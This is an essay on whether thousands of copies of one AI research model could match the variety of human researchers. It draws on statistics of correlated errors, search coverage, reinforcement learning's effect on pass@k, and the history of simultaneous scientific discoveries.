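# Would many copies of one AI researcher match the diversity of human science?

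## What does it mean to run many copies of one AI researcher, and why might variety be lost?

Automated AI research means having AI systems do the work of AI researchers, such as thinking up experiments, writing the code, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Much of the interest in it comes from the fact that software can be copied. Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power, but its owner can then run as many copies side by side as the available machines will hold. If a model became as good as a first-rate human researcher, thousands of copies could start work on the same day, whereas each additional human researcher of that level might need twenty years of education.

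In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the non-profit Forethought Research, suggests that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. A company whose AI could do research at that level, he says, might run thousands or millions of copies. Each generation of AI would then help to design the next, and progress could keep speeding up, a process forecasters call an intelligence explosion.

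Critics object that a thousand copies of one AI researcher would lack the variety of a thousand human researchers, because the copies would know the same things, reach for the same methods and overlook the same possibilities. On this view, human science owes a good deal to people who disagree with one another and to people who stumble on something nobody was looking for. The objection is hard to pin down, partly because "copy" and "variety" can each mean several things. Here, a copy is one running instance of a model, and an approach is a distinct way of attacking a research problem, not a rewording of an old one.

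The idea that an AI can do research has become much less hypothetical. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison by Favaro and Clark of human researchers and Anthropic's models on AI research decisions. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Running many copies doesn't look like the hard part either. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly trends: about 1.5 times more computing per dollar, 2.5 times more spending on hardware, and algorithms that need a third as much computing for the same result. Together these give roughly tenfold growth a year in effective computing. If that growth lasted a decade, which they acknowledge is a big assumption, then for each AI instance that can run today there could be more instances than there are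 people on Earth.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) uses a more modest version of the scenario. Interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine each person at their company replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast. Together, the copies would do 900 times as much mental labour. The interviewees guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Most attributed the gap between the increase in labour and the increase in progress to the computing power and time that experiments need. One also doubted that more workers would finish proportionally more projects, since work can be hard to divide and the copies might spend their time reviewing one another's code.

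They didn't name sameness as a bottleneck, and the set-up helps explain why. The scenario multiplies every employee by 30, which preserves the original mix of people. A company of 1,000 people would become one of 30,000 workers with 1,000 different minds among them, whereas a company running 30,000 copies of a single AI model would start with only one mind.

### What copies share and where they can differ

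Copies share the same weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how a model responds to any input. They have therefore all learned from the same papers and code, with the same gaps. They also share preferences, because after the first stage of training, developers train a model further on ratings and rewards. This shapes what the model treats as a good answer, which ideas it finds promising and when it considers a job finished. Two people from the same doctoral programme have some of this in common, but they also had different childhoods, first jobs and supervisors.

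Two copies of one AI researcher need not behave alike. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random, so two copies with identical instructions can diverge within a sentence and end up running different experiments. But all the copies draw from the same probabilities. Among a thousand copies, an approach with a one in a hundred chance will appear about ten times, while one with a one in a billion chance will almost certainly not appear. A company would have no easy way of learning that the rarer approach was missing.

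Instructions change how likely a copy is to produce a given idea. A copy told to avoid the standard method, or to start from a result in statistical physics, will give some weight to ideas that it would otherwise hardly ever produce. Documents and tools have a similar effect. For example, a copy with access to a chip simulator can notice things that a copy with only a text editor cannot. Experience also makes copies differ. A copy that has spent a month watching one family of methods fail has reasons to doubt those methods, held in its notes and working memory, that the other copies lack. Human careers diverge in much the same way, but the copies all interpret their separate experiences with the same weights, so two copies that see the same surprising graph are liable to explain it away in the same manner.

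Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower body of material, makes a deeper change because it alters the weights. The result is strictly a close relative of the original model rather than a copy. One person Forethought interviewed expected a company with plenty of AI labour to make many such specialists, because fine-tuning uses a small share of computing power and a shortage of skilled people limits it today. Another raised the possibility that sameness is an asset. Human companies lose effort to poor communication and to employees whose aims differ from the firm's, and workers with identical weights might coordinate better. Making the copies more varied could therefore weaken their coordination.

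### Four things that "diversity" can mean

Suppose that a laboratory wants to make its next model cheaper to train. Variety among its researchers could show up in four places.

- **Problems chosen.** One researcher decides that the real waste lies in the training data, another that it lies in machines standing idle between runs.
- **Approaches tried.** Ten people who agree that the data is the problem may still attack it in ten ways, or all in one.
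- **Judgements made.** A small experiment shows a slight gain. Someone has to decide whether it deserves an expensive large run, and reasonable people will disagree.
- **Errors committed.** A mistake in the evaluation code makes a useless change look good. If the person who checks the work tends to make different mistakes, the error has a fair chance of coming to light.

Copies of one AI researcher may do well on one kind of variety and badly on another. A manager, human or AI, can spread them over many problems mostly by handing out a list. Spreading them over many approaches is harder if the list comes from the same model.

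Variety in judgement is even harder to preserve, because every copy applies the same rules of thumb. An interviewee in the Forethought study noted that some techniques fail in small models and work in large ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training models on people's ratings, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, though it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. In a field of people with different habits, somebody may persist with an idea that fails at small scale. If every copy drops whatever fails in a small test, nobody in the population will pursue the idea, however many copies there are.

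Copies may share errors. Mistakes in code are relatively easy to catch, since a program either passes its tests or it does not. But one interviewee described a broader kind of bug, in which a researcher is confused about the question, designs an experiment based on that confusion, and realises the question was misguided only after seeing the results. A second copy reviewing the work may share the confusion. If it does, its agreement looks like independent confirmation but adds very little.

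### Ava and the duplication machine

The clearest exchange on whether any of this matters is in the comments on *Rebooting the Singularity*, a July 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University. The post announced a paper he wrote with Davidson defending the singularity hypothesis, the idea that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. A sceptical reply there is probably by titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist. Kirk-Giannini thanks the commenter for work on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of an intelligence explosion, and titotal had published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) the month before.

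The dispute concerns gamma, a parameter that describes how the number of AI researchers grows with effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in software. The paper sets gamma to 1 by default, so doubling effective compute doubles the number of researchers. Other growth models include the same assumption without a named parameter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, summarises one in which the input to research, once AI does all of it, is *c* × *A*(*t*), where *c* is a fixed stock of computing power and *A*(*t*) is the efficiency of the software at time *t*. This model has no term for overlap between copies, so every copy counts in full.

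The critic doubted this for two reasons. First, doubling a model's thinking time or training time does not double the quality of its results, because accuracy rises linearly while the computing required grows exponentially. Second, AI systems run in parallel are clones of each other, whereas each person hired brings new ideas, training and background.

Kirk-Giannini answered the first doubt by arguing that people copy a researcher so that the copies can work on different tasks, not to make the answer to one task more accurate.

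He replied to the second doubt with a thought experiment. He imagined a machine that could make any number of copies of Ava, a talented engineer at a top laboratory, and asked whether *n* copies of her would contribute more or less research, weighted for quality, than *n* additional hires. He granted that the copies would arrive with no new ideas, training or background. But he argued that engineers often retrain and have new ideas, and that a copy of Ava who spent a year on chip design would know things the original did not. The pool of talent is also fixed, and the laboratory takes the best candidates first, so the more people it hires, the further they fall below Ava on average. He concluded that gamma = 1, though not true by definition, is approximately right for any AI with the mental flexibility of a human researcher.

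If Davidson is right that a few dozen people drive the largest advances, then a lab's thousandth hire will be much less able than its first. The $100 million signing bonuses that Meta reportedly offered suggest that employers think so too. Copying an AI researcher, by contrast, expands the staff without lowering its average ability.

The critic accepted that a couple of extra Avas would raise output roughly in proportion, but argued that returns would diminish as more were added. A large software company staffed entirely by Avas would be a brittle "groupthink factory" that entrenched all her blind spots and biases. Scientific progress, the critic said, typically comes from collaboration and fierce disagreement, and rarely from a lone genius. Counting tasks also overstates the value of the copies, because quality matters more than quantity here. Asking five instances of ChatGPT for project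 ideas does not produce a final idea five times as good. The critic thought the whole argument rested on a hidden assumption that AI will at some point stop behaving like a language model and start behaving like a "little guy in the computer".

Kirk-Giannini and his critic are partly describing different companies. Kirk-Giannini adds Avas to a laboratory that still employs everyone else, so other people remain to notice what she misses. His critic replaces the entire staff. Full automation with a single model looks more like the second case, which favours the critic. Kirk-Giannini's Ava argument also compares workers' ability one at a time, but a research group's output depends on how much their findings overlap as well, so a weaker engineer who tries something no Ava would try can add more than another Ava.

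But the critic assumes that Ava's blind spots would survive retraining, new instructions and experimental results, and nobody in the thread tests this assumption. Only some of them would. An experiment that refutes one of Ava's favourite ideas gives Ava a reason to drop it, just as it would a human researcher. The blind spots most likely to last concern experiments that no copy of Ava thinks of running.

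Small numbers also cannot settle the matter. If gamma is read as an exponent, a value of 0.9 means that doubling the compute gives 1.87 times the researchers, which few people would notice. A millionfold increase would give about 250,000 times as many, a loss of three quarters. And a steady exponent may be the wrong shape altogether. If there is an approach that no Ava would ever try, the millionth copy is no more likely to find it than the tenth. (A further discount in the forecasting models, the parallelization exponent, covers the losses that any crowd of researchers suffers, copied or not.)

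### Equal to whom?

Whether the copies are "worth *n* researchers" also depends on which researchers they have to match. The easiest comparison is with a single laboratory, which copies could match with rather little variety. Its staff already share a codebase, a set of goals and a view of what works, and its managers chose them partly for fitting in. A fair test would give both groups the same problems and the same computing budget.

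Matching a whole field would be harder. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI. A million copies would far outnumber them, but those people work for rival organisations that try different approaches. When one laboratory gives up on a method, another may keep going. To match the field, the copies would have to cover all the approaches its members try, including those that most members think are foolish.

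All of human science is the hardest standard, and some forecasts use it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare the growth of human research effort, at most 4% a year, with the growth of AI cognitive labour, roughly 25-fold a year, and expect AI labour to far exceed humanity's collective thinking power. These figures measure the amount of labour, not its variety. Human science also includes botanists, metallurgists and people working on questions that look pointless to everyone else, and nobody can predict which of them will matter to a problem in another discipline.

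With any of these groups, the answer depends on whether we compare equal numbers of copies and people, or compare the group with as many copies as a company can afford. A thousand copies might cover far fewer approaches than a thousand people, while a million copies might cover more. The right group to compare against also depends on what is being forecast. An intelligence explosion in AI software requires copies to outdo the AI laboratories, and perhaps the field, but they could do that and still miss much of what human science as a whole would have found.

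## When does it matter that researchers think alike?

The harm done when researchers think alike depends on their task. When they review a paper, forecast an experiment's result or decide which project to fund, their laboratory combines many opinions into one verdict, and a mistake that most of them share will end up in that verdict. When they search for a method that works, one success in a thousand attempts may be enough, and the failures do little harm beyond the resources they use. Similarity harms both kinds of work, but adding more copies can often make up for it in a search, while doing very little to improve a verdict.

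### Combining opinions

Suppose a group of reviewers estimates how much money a new training method would save, and each reviewer is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. Each error has a shared part, such as a misconception that all the reviewers picked up from the same papers, and a part specific to that reviewer. Averaging the estimates cancels most of the reviewer-specific parts, because some are too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce the shared part.

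Let σ² be the variance of one reviewer's error (its average squared size), and let ρ be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, running from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The common part then has variance ρσ² and the peculiar part (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over *n* reviewers divides only the peculiar part by *n*, so the variance of the average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

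The average of *m* independent reviewers would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.1, ten reviewers are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9. A thousand independent reviewers would shrink the typical error from 10 points to about 0.3, but a thousand with a correlation of 0.1 would shrink it only to 3.2, and adding a million more would barely change that.

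Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply the formula for that number to repeated answers from one language model. They calculate that when the correlation between answers is ρ = 0.1, the hundredth answer adds about 0.008 times as much information as an independent answer would.

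Measured correlations among AI models are mostly well above 0.1. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Rewording the instructions or adding randomness changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Human annotators are not fully independent either, but they overlap less than the models do. Kohli estimates that ten of them are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

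Those were different models, and copies of one model should be at least as similar. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim ran the nearest test in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). They trained two judges from the same starting model with different random seeds, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. More capable models do not seem to be more independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, had an average error correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to two independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes.

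However, a reviewer who makes different mistakes is of limited help if they make many more of them. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones, the effective number of judges doubled, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models from rival companies on their own.

### Searching for something that works

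In a search, the useful quantity is coverage, the number of distinct approaches that the group tries at least once. Suppose that each of *n* researchers picks one approach without consulting the others, and that *p* is the chance that any one of them picks a particular approach. All *n* miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one of them tries it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding this up over all the approaches gives the expected coverage:

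Σ [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ].

If a problem has 100 possible approaches and 100 people each pick one at random, they will try about 63 of them on average. They miss the other 37 because some people pick the same approach. Suppose instead that 100 copies of an AI researcher each have a 90% chance of picking one of five favourite approaches, with the remaining 10% spread evenly over the other 95. The copies will almost certainly try all five favourites, but each copy has only about a one in a thousand chance of picking any particular one of the others. Together they will try between 14 and 15 approaches on average.

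About 900 copies would match the hundred people. If copies are cheap, a company can afford to run enough of them to make up for a strong bias that leaves some approaches with a low probability. Extra copies don't help when an approach has zero probability. Suppose a second AI researcher has the same five favourites but spreads its last 10% of choices over only 45 of the other approaches, and never thinks of the remaining 50.

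| Number of researchers | People who choose evenly | Copies that neglect 95 approaches | Copies that neglect 45 and never try 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 14.5 | 14 |
| 900 | 100 | 63 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The two AI researchers look practically the same with a hundred copies of each, but with ten thousand, one has tried every idea and the other only half of them. A small trial therefore can't show whether a model would produce the missing ideas rarely or never.

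Whether an approach is rare or absent in practice also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a small probability *p* of producing an approach, it takes about 0.69/*p* attempts to have an even chance of seeing it at least once. That is roughly 700 attempts for a one in a thousand approach and 700 million for a one in a billion approach. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so it would eventually produce any approach if no options were discarded. But the software that draws the text often discards the least likely options, for example by keeping only the most likely fragments that together make up 95% of the probability. An approach that depends on a discarded fragment then has zero probability.

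So far, the researchers have chosen their approaches without coordinating. If a manager instead gives each of the hundred copies a different approach, they cover all 100, which is 37 more than the people who chose for themselves. The copies' narrow preferences no longer matter because the manager chooses. A manager could assign approaches to people too. The result assumes that someone can list all 100 approaches and that a copy assigned an unusual one doesn't drift back to a favourite.

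The example also overstates the diversity of human scientists, who favour some approaches over others too. If they concentrate on a few approaches, fewer than 900 copies would be enough to match them.

### When experiments are scarce

Coverage is most valuable when trying an approach takes few resources. If each of the 900 copies ran its own experiment, about 810 would go to the same five approaches. A sensible laboratory would collect the proposals first and run each distinct one once, which cuts 900 experiments to about 63. But in AI research, even 63 large training runs may be more than a company can afford. The AI company employees whom Forethought interviewed mostly said that computing power and waiting time would hold the copies back.

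Suppose only one of the 100 approaches works, and the laboratory can test only five. Choosing five at random finds it 5% of the time. If the copies have good research taste, and their five favourites include the right approach 60% of the time, they do twelve times better than a perfectly varied group choosing at random. If their shared taste is bad, and their favourites include it only 2% of the time, they do worse than chance, and a vote among a million copies would pick the same five. When the laboratory can test only a few approaches, success again depends on judgement, and the ceiling of 1/ρ applies.

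Bay and Yearick measured how much it helps to be able to check answers. They used records of a small Llama model attempting 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the model's most common answer was right for only 45%, and this figure hardly changed after about 64 attempts. When the model tends towards a wrong answer, more attempts only make that answer more reliably the most common one. Someone with an answer key could pick out the right answer for the full 88%. In research, checking an answer often takes an experiment, so a laboratory that can run few experiments is closer to the 45%.

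### How quickly do more attempts pay off?

Researchers have tested the search formula on AI models by giving one model many attempts at the same set of problems. The usual measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The arithmetic is the same as for coverage, with problems in place of approaches and *p* as the model's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt.

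On a single problem, each extra batch of attempts cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same factor, so that chance falls quickly. Across a set of problems of mixed difficulty, the unsolved share falls more slowly, because the easy problems are solved early and only hard ones remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why this decline usually follows a power law. In the derivation in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), the unsolved share after *k* attempts per problem is proportional to *k*^(−α), where α is small if the set contains many very hard problems. If α is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts.

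On some problem sets, the gains from repeated attempts shrink even sooner. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reports the results of 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 very hard mathematics problems. One run solved 29% of them, and all 32 together solved 46%. If the model had had a 29% chance of solving each problem on every run, 32 runs would have solved practically all of them. The second run added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. An Epoch AI researcher then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

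Even that doesn't prove the probability was zero. Epoch AI points out that if a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it would need about 709 attempts for a 50% chance of success. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a later test in which one of ten extra GPT-5.4 runs solved a problem from the benchmark's hardest tier that no model had solved before.

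When Epoch AI pooled the GPT-5 runs with 95 others, by models from several developers, the total share of problems solved rose from 46% to 57%. Much of the gain came from ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other system in the pool did and was the only one that could search the web. For these problems, a new tool seems to have added more variety than different weights. That is encouraging for anyone planning to run copies of one model, since the copies can have different tools.

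Epoch AI guessed that the combined score of all those models would level off below 70%, however many times they were run. Claude Fable 5 has since scored 87%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That score is on a corrected version of the benchmark, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's estimated limit applied to the models of 2025, and a better model can have a decent chance of finding solutions that its predecessor would not have found in thousands of attempts.

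Long programming tasks, which look more like research, show the same clustering of successes. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gave nine recent models four attempts at each of 69 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 18.5% of its attempts and solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have solved about 56%. On 38 of the tasks, every model failed all four attempts. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in only 10.1% of its attempts, against 17.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, yet over four attempts it solved 27.5% of the tasks to Fable's 24.6%. That is a difference of just two tasks, but it illustrates how a less reliable model can solve more tasks if its successes are less clustered.

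### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can find?

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make models good at mathematics and programming. In one version, a model attempts a problem several times, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Because the probabilities of all possible attempts sum to one, other attempts become less probable overall. Training could therefore make unusual but correct solutions go from rare to practically absent.

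*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. In one training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while success within 256 attempts fell. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of those problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Making the trained model's output more random recovered only part of the loss. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did widen the range of problems the learning model could solve.

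The narrowing seems to happen because training continues on problems the model can already solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that a model with a one in eight chance of solving a problem is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't add to the range of problems the model can solve, but it keeps shifting probability towards the most likely solution. They trained a model on the same mathematics problems 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, first-attempt success on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

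Training also enabled the model to solve some problems that it had previously failed in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems that it had failed in all eight practice attempts, its success rate within 256 attempts rose above the untrained model's on the harder tests. A milder version of this method raised first-attempt success on a set of olympiad problems from 28.5% to 37.1% and left success within 256 attempts unchanged at 78.5%. A standard training method lowered success within 256 attempts to 68.7%.

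Other recent results support this. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning to write formal specifications of programs solved 33 problems that its starting version had missed in 256 attempts, and failed only one that the starting version had solved. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests that studies disagree because learning hard problems can widen a model's range, but forgetting easier ones can hide the gain. This kind of training often narrows a model's range, but developers can avoid at least some of the narrowing.

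All these studies count how many problems a model solves, but not how many ways it can solve each one. A model that could once prove a theorem in ten ways and can now prove it in only one would get the same score. A student sitting an exam doesn't need the other nine proofs, but a population of researchers might, because one of the nine could use the only method that also works on the next problem.

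## What do simultaneous discoveries show about how replaceable scientists are?

Copies of an AI researcher would repeat one another's work, but human scientists do that too. Sociologists call a discovery a multiple when two or more researchers or teams make it independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. If most discoveries are like these, science could lose almost any one scientist without losing much knowledge. That would weaken the claim that progress depends on rare and unusual minds, which is part of the argument that copies could not match human science.

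### Counting multiples

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known early list of simultaneous discoveries in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They searched histories of the sciences and of mechanical invention and collected 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. For example, they credited four people with discovering sunspots in 1611. They argued that an invention needs able people and existing parts. Nobody could build a steamboat before there were steam engines. They believed the proportion of able people is roughly constant in any large society, so the timing of an invention is determined by when its parts become available.

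The sociologist Robert Merton, working with Elinor Barber, examined 264 multiples (discoveries made independently by two or more scientists) and reported the results in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). Most had two discoverers, but two cases had nine. The discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of the cases and spanned ten years or more in about a third.

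Merton thought that multiples were the normal pattern and that singletons, the discoveries made only once, needed explaining. He argued that many singletons are interrupted multiples. A scientist reads a rival's paper, sees that the problem is solved and drops the work, so historians never learn of the second discovery. Other duplicates are found only when someone reads the unpublished notebooks of a secretive researcher such as Henry Cavendish. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton suggested that scholars had neglected multiples partly because scientists find quarrels over priority embarrassing.

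Surveys catch some cases that histories miss. For *Competition in Science* (1974), Warren Hagstrom asked more than 1,700 American academic scientists whether anyone had ever published their result before they could. Over 60% said this had happened at least once. This figure is a share of scientists rather than discoveries, so someone with fifty papers who was beaten to publication once counts the same as someone who was beaten ten times.

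### Did they find the same thing?

A list of multiples depends on someone judging that two findings match. Thomas Kuhn questioned one of the most famous matches in *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959). He found that, of twelve scientists who had grasped parts of the idea in the first half of the nineteenth century, hardly any two had said the same thing. Some worked on engines, some on electricity and some on body heat in animals. In Kuhn's account, they produced pieces of a theory that others later assembled, and it looks as if all twelve had discovered energy conservation only in hindsight.

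In *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message* (1983), the economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter rule, under which a person counts as a discoverer only if the idea was the main point of their work. A passing remark would not count just because a later reader who already knows the idea can recognise it there. A rule like this would shorten the classic lists of simultaneous discoveries.

Some simultaneous discoveries are clearly the same discovery, as when two mathematicians prove the same theorem. In many other cases, the discoverers themselves thought they had found the same thing. Merton reported that 92% of simultaneous discoveries before 1700 led to disputes over priority, compared with 33% in the first half of the twentieth century. People seldom dispute credit for unrelated ideas, although a broad resemblance can be enough to start a dispute.

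In *Idea Twins*, Michaël Bikard (2020) used a more systematic method to identify simultaneous discoveries. He searched for papers from about the same time that later authors regularly cite together, in the same brackets, as sources for one claim. This produced a list of several hundred simultaneous discoveries in recent science. The method relies on many specialists with no stake in the question to judge whether two discoveries are the same, rather than on a historian looking for simultaneous discoveries. Bikard made the list to compare how the same idea fares when it comes from different places, such as a university and a company. The list doesn't show what share of all discoveries are simultaneous, because it includes only pairs that specialists regularly cite together.

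Scientists who independently make the same discovery can reach it in different ways. In developing calculus, Newton treated curves as the paths of quantities changing over time, whereas Leibniz worked with sums and differences of infinitely small quantities. A list of simultaneous discoveries counts calculus once, without recording the two approaches. Such lists can therefore make scientists look more alike than they were, and copies of one AI researcher could match humans' discoveries while using fewer approaches.

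### What chance alone would produce

Some simultaneous discoveries would occur even if scientists chose their problems at random. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this by imagining a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for an apple on a tree that holds a thousand. Some apples end up in one man's hand, some are grabbed by several men, and many stay untouched. By the same arithmetic, a hundred people choosing at random among a hundred approaches would cover about 63 of them.

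Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist, developed the idea in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979). Suppose that many scientists each have a small chance of making a particular discovery, and that μ is the average number who will make it. If they work independently, the number of finders follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly *k* finders as

*P*(*k*) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / *k*!

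With μ = 1, the probability that nobody makes a given discovery is 1/e, or about 37%. The probability that exactly one scientist does is also about 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. Of a thousand possible discoveries, scientists would make about 632 and miss 368, at least until somebody put in more effort. About 264 of the 632 would be multiples, even though all the discoveries were equally easy and timely.

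Simonton also compiled his own list of 579 multiples. The table gives the share of cases in each list with two, three, four or more finders, next to the shares the formula predicts.

| Finders | Ogburn and Thomas | Merton | Simonton | Poisson, μ = 1 | Poisson, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 68% | 78% | 70% | 46% |
| 3 | 24% | 19% | 18% | 23% | 30% |
| 4 | 6% | 6% | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 5 or more | 9% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 9% |

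In all three lists, pairs are by far the largest group. That looks much more like chance, with an average of about one finder per discovery, than like inevitability. If discoveries were so ripe that five people would find each one on average, cases with five finders would be twice as common as cases with two.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of μ, because the ratio of triplets to pairs should equal μ/3. Ogburn and Thomas's list gives a μ of 1.2, Merton's 0.85 and Simonton's 0.7. These values imply that nobody made between 30% and 50% of the possible discoveries. But this estimate assumes the model is correct, and the model ignores communication. Once a discovery is published, most people stop looking for it, including some who would have found it later.

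### The same effort, unevenly spread

Simonton's simplest model assumes that every discovery has the same average number of finders. Real scientists crowd into some problems and neglect others. Suppose that half of the thousand possible discoveries average two finders and the other half average none, so the total is still a thousand finds. All 500 neglected discoveries go unmade. So do about 68 of the popular ones, because a discovery that averages two finders has an e^(−2), or 13.5%, chance of having none. Scientists would then miss about 57% of the possible discoveries, compared with 37% if every discovery averaged one finder.

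Meanwhile, the number of multiples rises from 264 to 297 when effort is concentrated on half the possibilities instead of spread evenly, and their share of the discoveries made rises from 42% to 69%. Frequent multiples are usually evidence that nobody is indispensable, but they can equally be a result of crowding. In a more extreme case, a tenth of the possible discoveries average ten finders each and the rest have none. Practically every discovery made is then a multiple, as Merton believed, but the community makes only 100 discoveries instead of the 632 it could have made.

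A population of copies could end up close to this extreme. Every copy would be perfectly replaceable, since another would soon make the same discoveries, but the population would still miss the other 900 discoveries.

### Races in structural biology

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, studies structural biology, where records show how close the second finder was and what science would have lost without the first. Historical lists show neither. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. Deposits usually stay confidential until publication, so if two teams deposit structures of the same protein before either becomes public, each had essentially finished without seeing the other's answer.

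Hill and Stein identified about 1,600 such races. The losing teams were only 2.5% less likely than the winners to publish, but they were 18% less likely to publish in one of the field's top ten journals, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations. Other scientists kept using the second paper, perhaps because it confirmed the first or included something the first had left out.

The winners of these races were clearly replaceable, because without them the structure would still have reached the archive, usually not much later. But this happens unusually easily in structural biology, where everyone already knows about the protein, laboratories share a small set of standard methods, and it is clear when a structure is finished. The races provide very little evidence about who would have thought of a new question or method.

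Simultaneous discoveries are also evidence that scientists crowd into the same problems. In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. The more promising proteins attracted more competition, and teams solved them faster but produced lower-quality structures. Scientists who agree about what matters will compete to solve the same problems, even when they have different backgrounds and work in different countries. Copies of one AI researcher would presumably agree more often, because they share a sense of what matters, though a single owner could tell them not to race.

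### Who was the replacement?

Ogburn and Thomas, and to a large extent Merton, saw discoveries as "in the air". Once the parts exist, someone will put them together, and it hardly matters who. The work of the physicist Lord Kelvin seems to support this. Merton went through about 400 of Kelvin's papers and addresses and found 32 discoveries that Kelvin acknowledged others had also made. Merton suggested that other scientists would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take many of them to make as many discoveries as the genius did alone.

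This supports part of Kirk-Giannini's case for making copies of Ava, the talented engineer, since one exceptional person can do the work of many. But those 32 discoveries involved 30 other scientists, and the person who could replace Kelvin was usually different for each discovery. So although a varied community can spare any one of its members, copies of one member might miss most of what the others would have found.

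Replacements can also take a long time to arrive. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported the same pattern in 1900. The rediscovery suggests that biologists would eventually have found the laws of inheritance without Mendel, but having them by 1870 required him or someone like him. Forecasts of how fast research will go need to account for a delay of 34 years.

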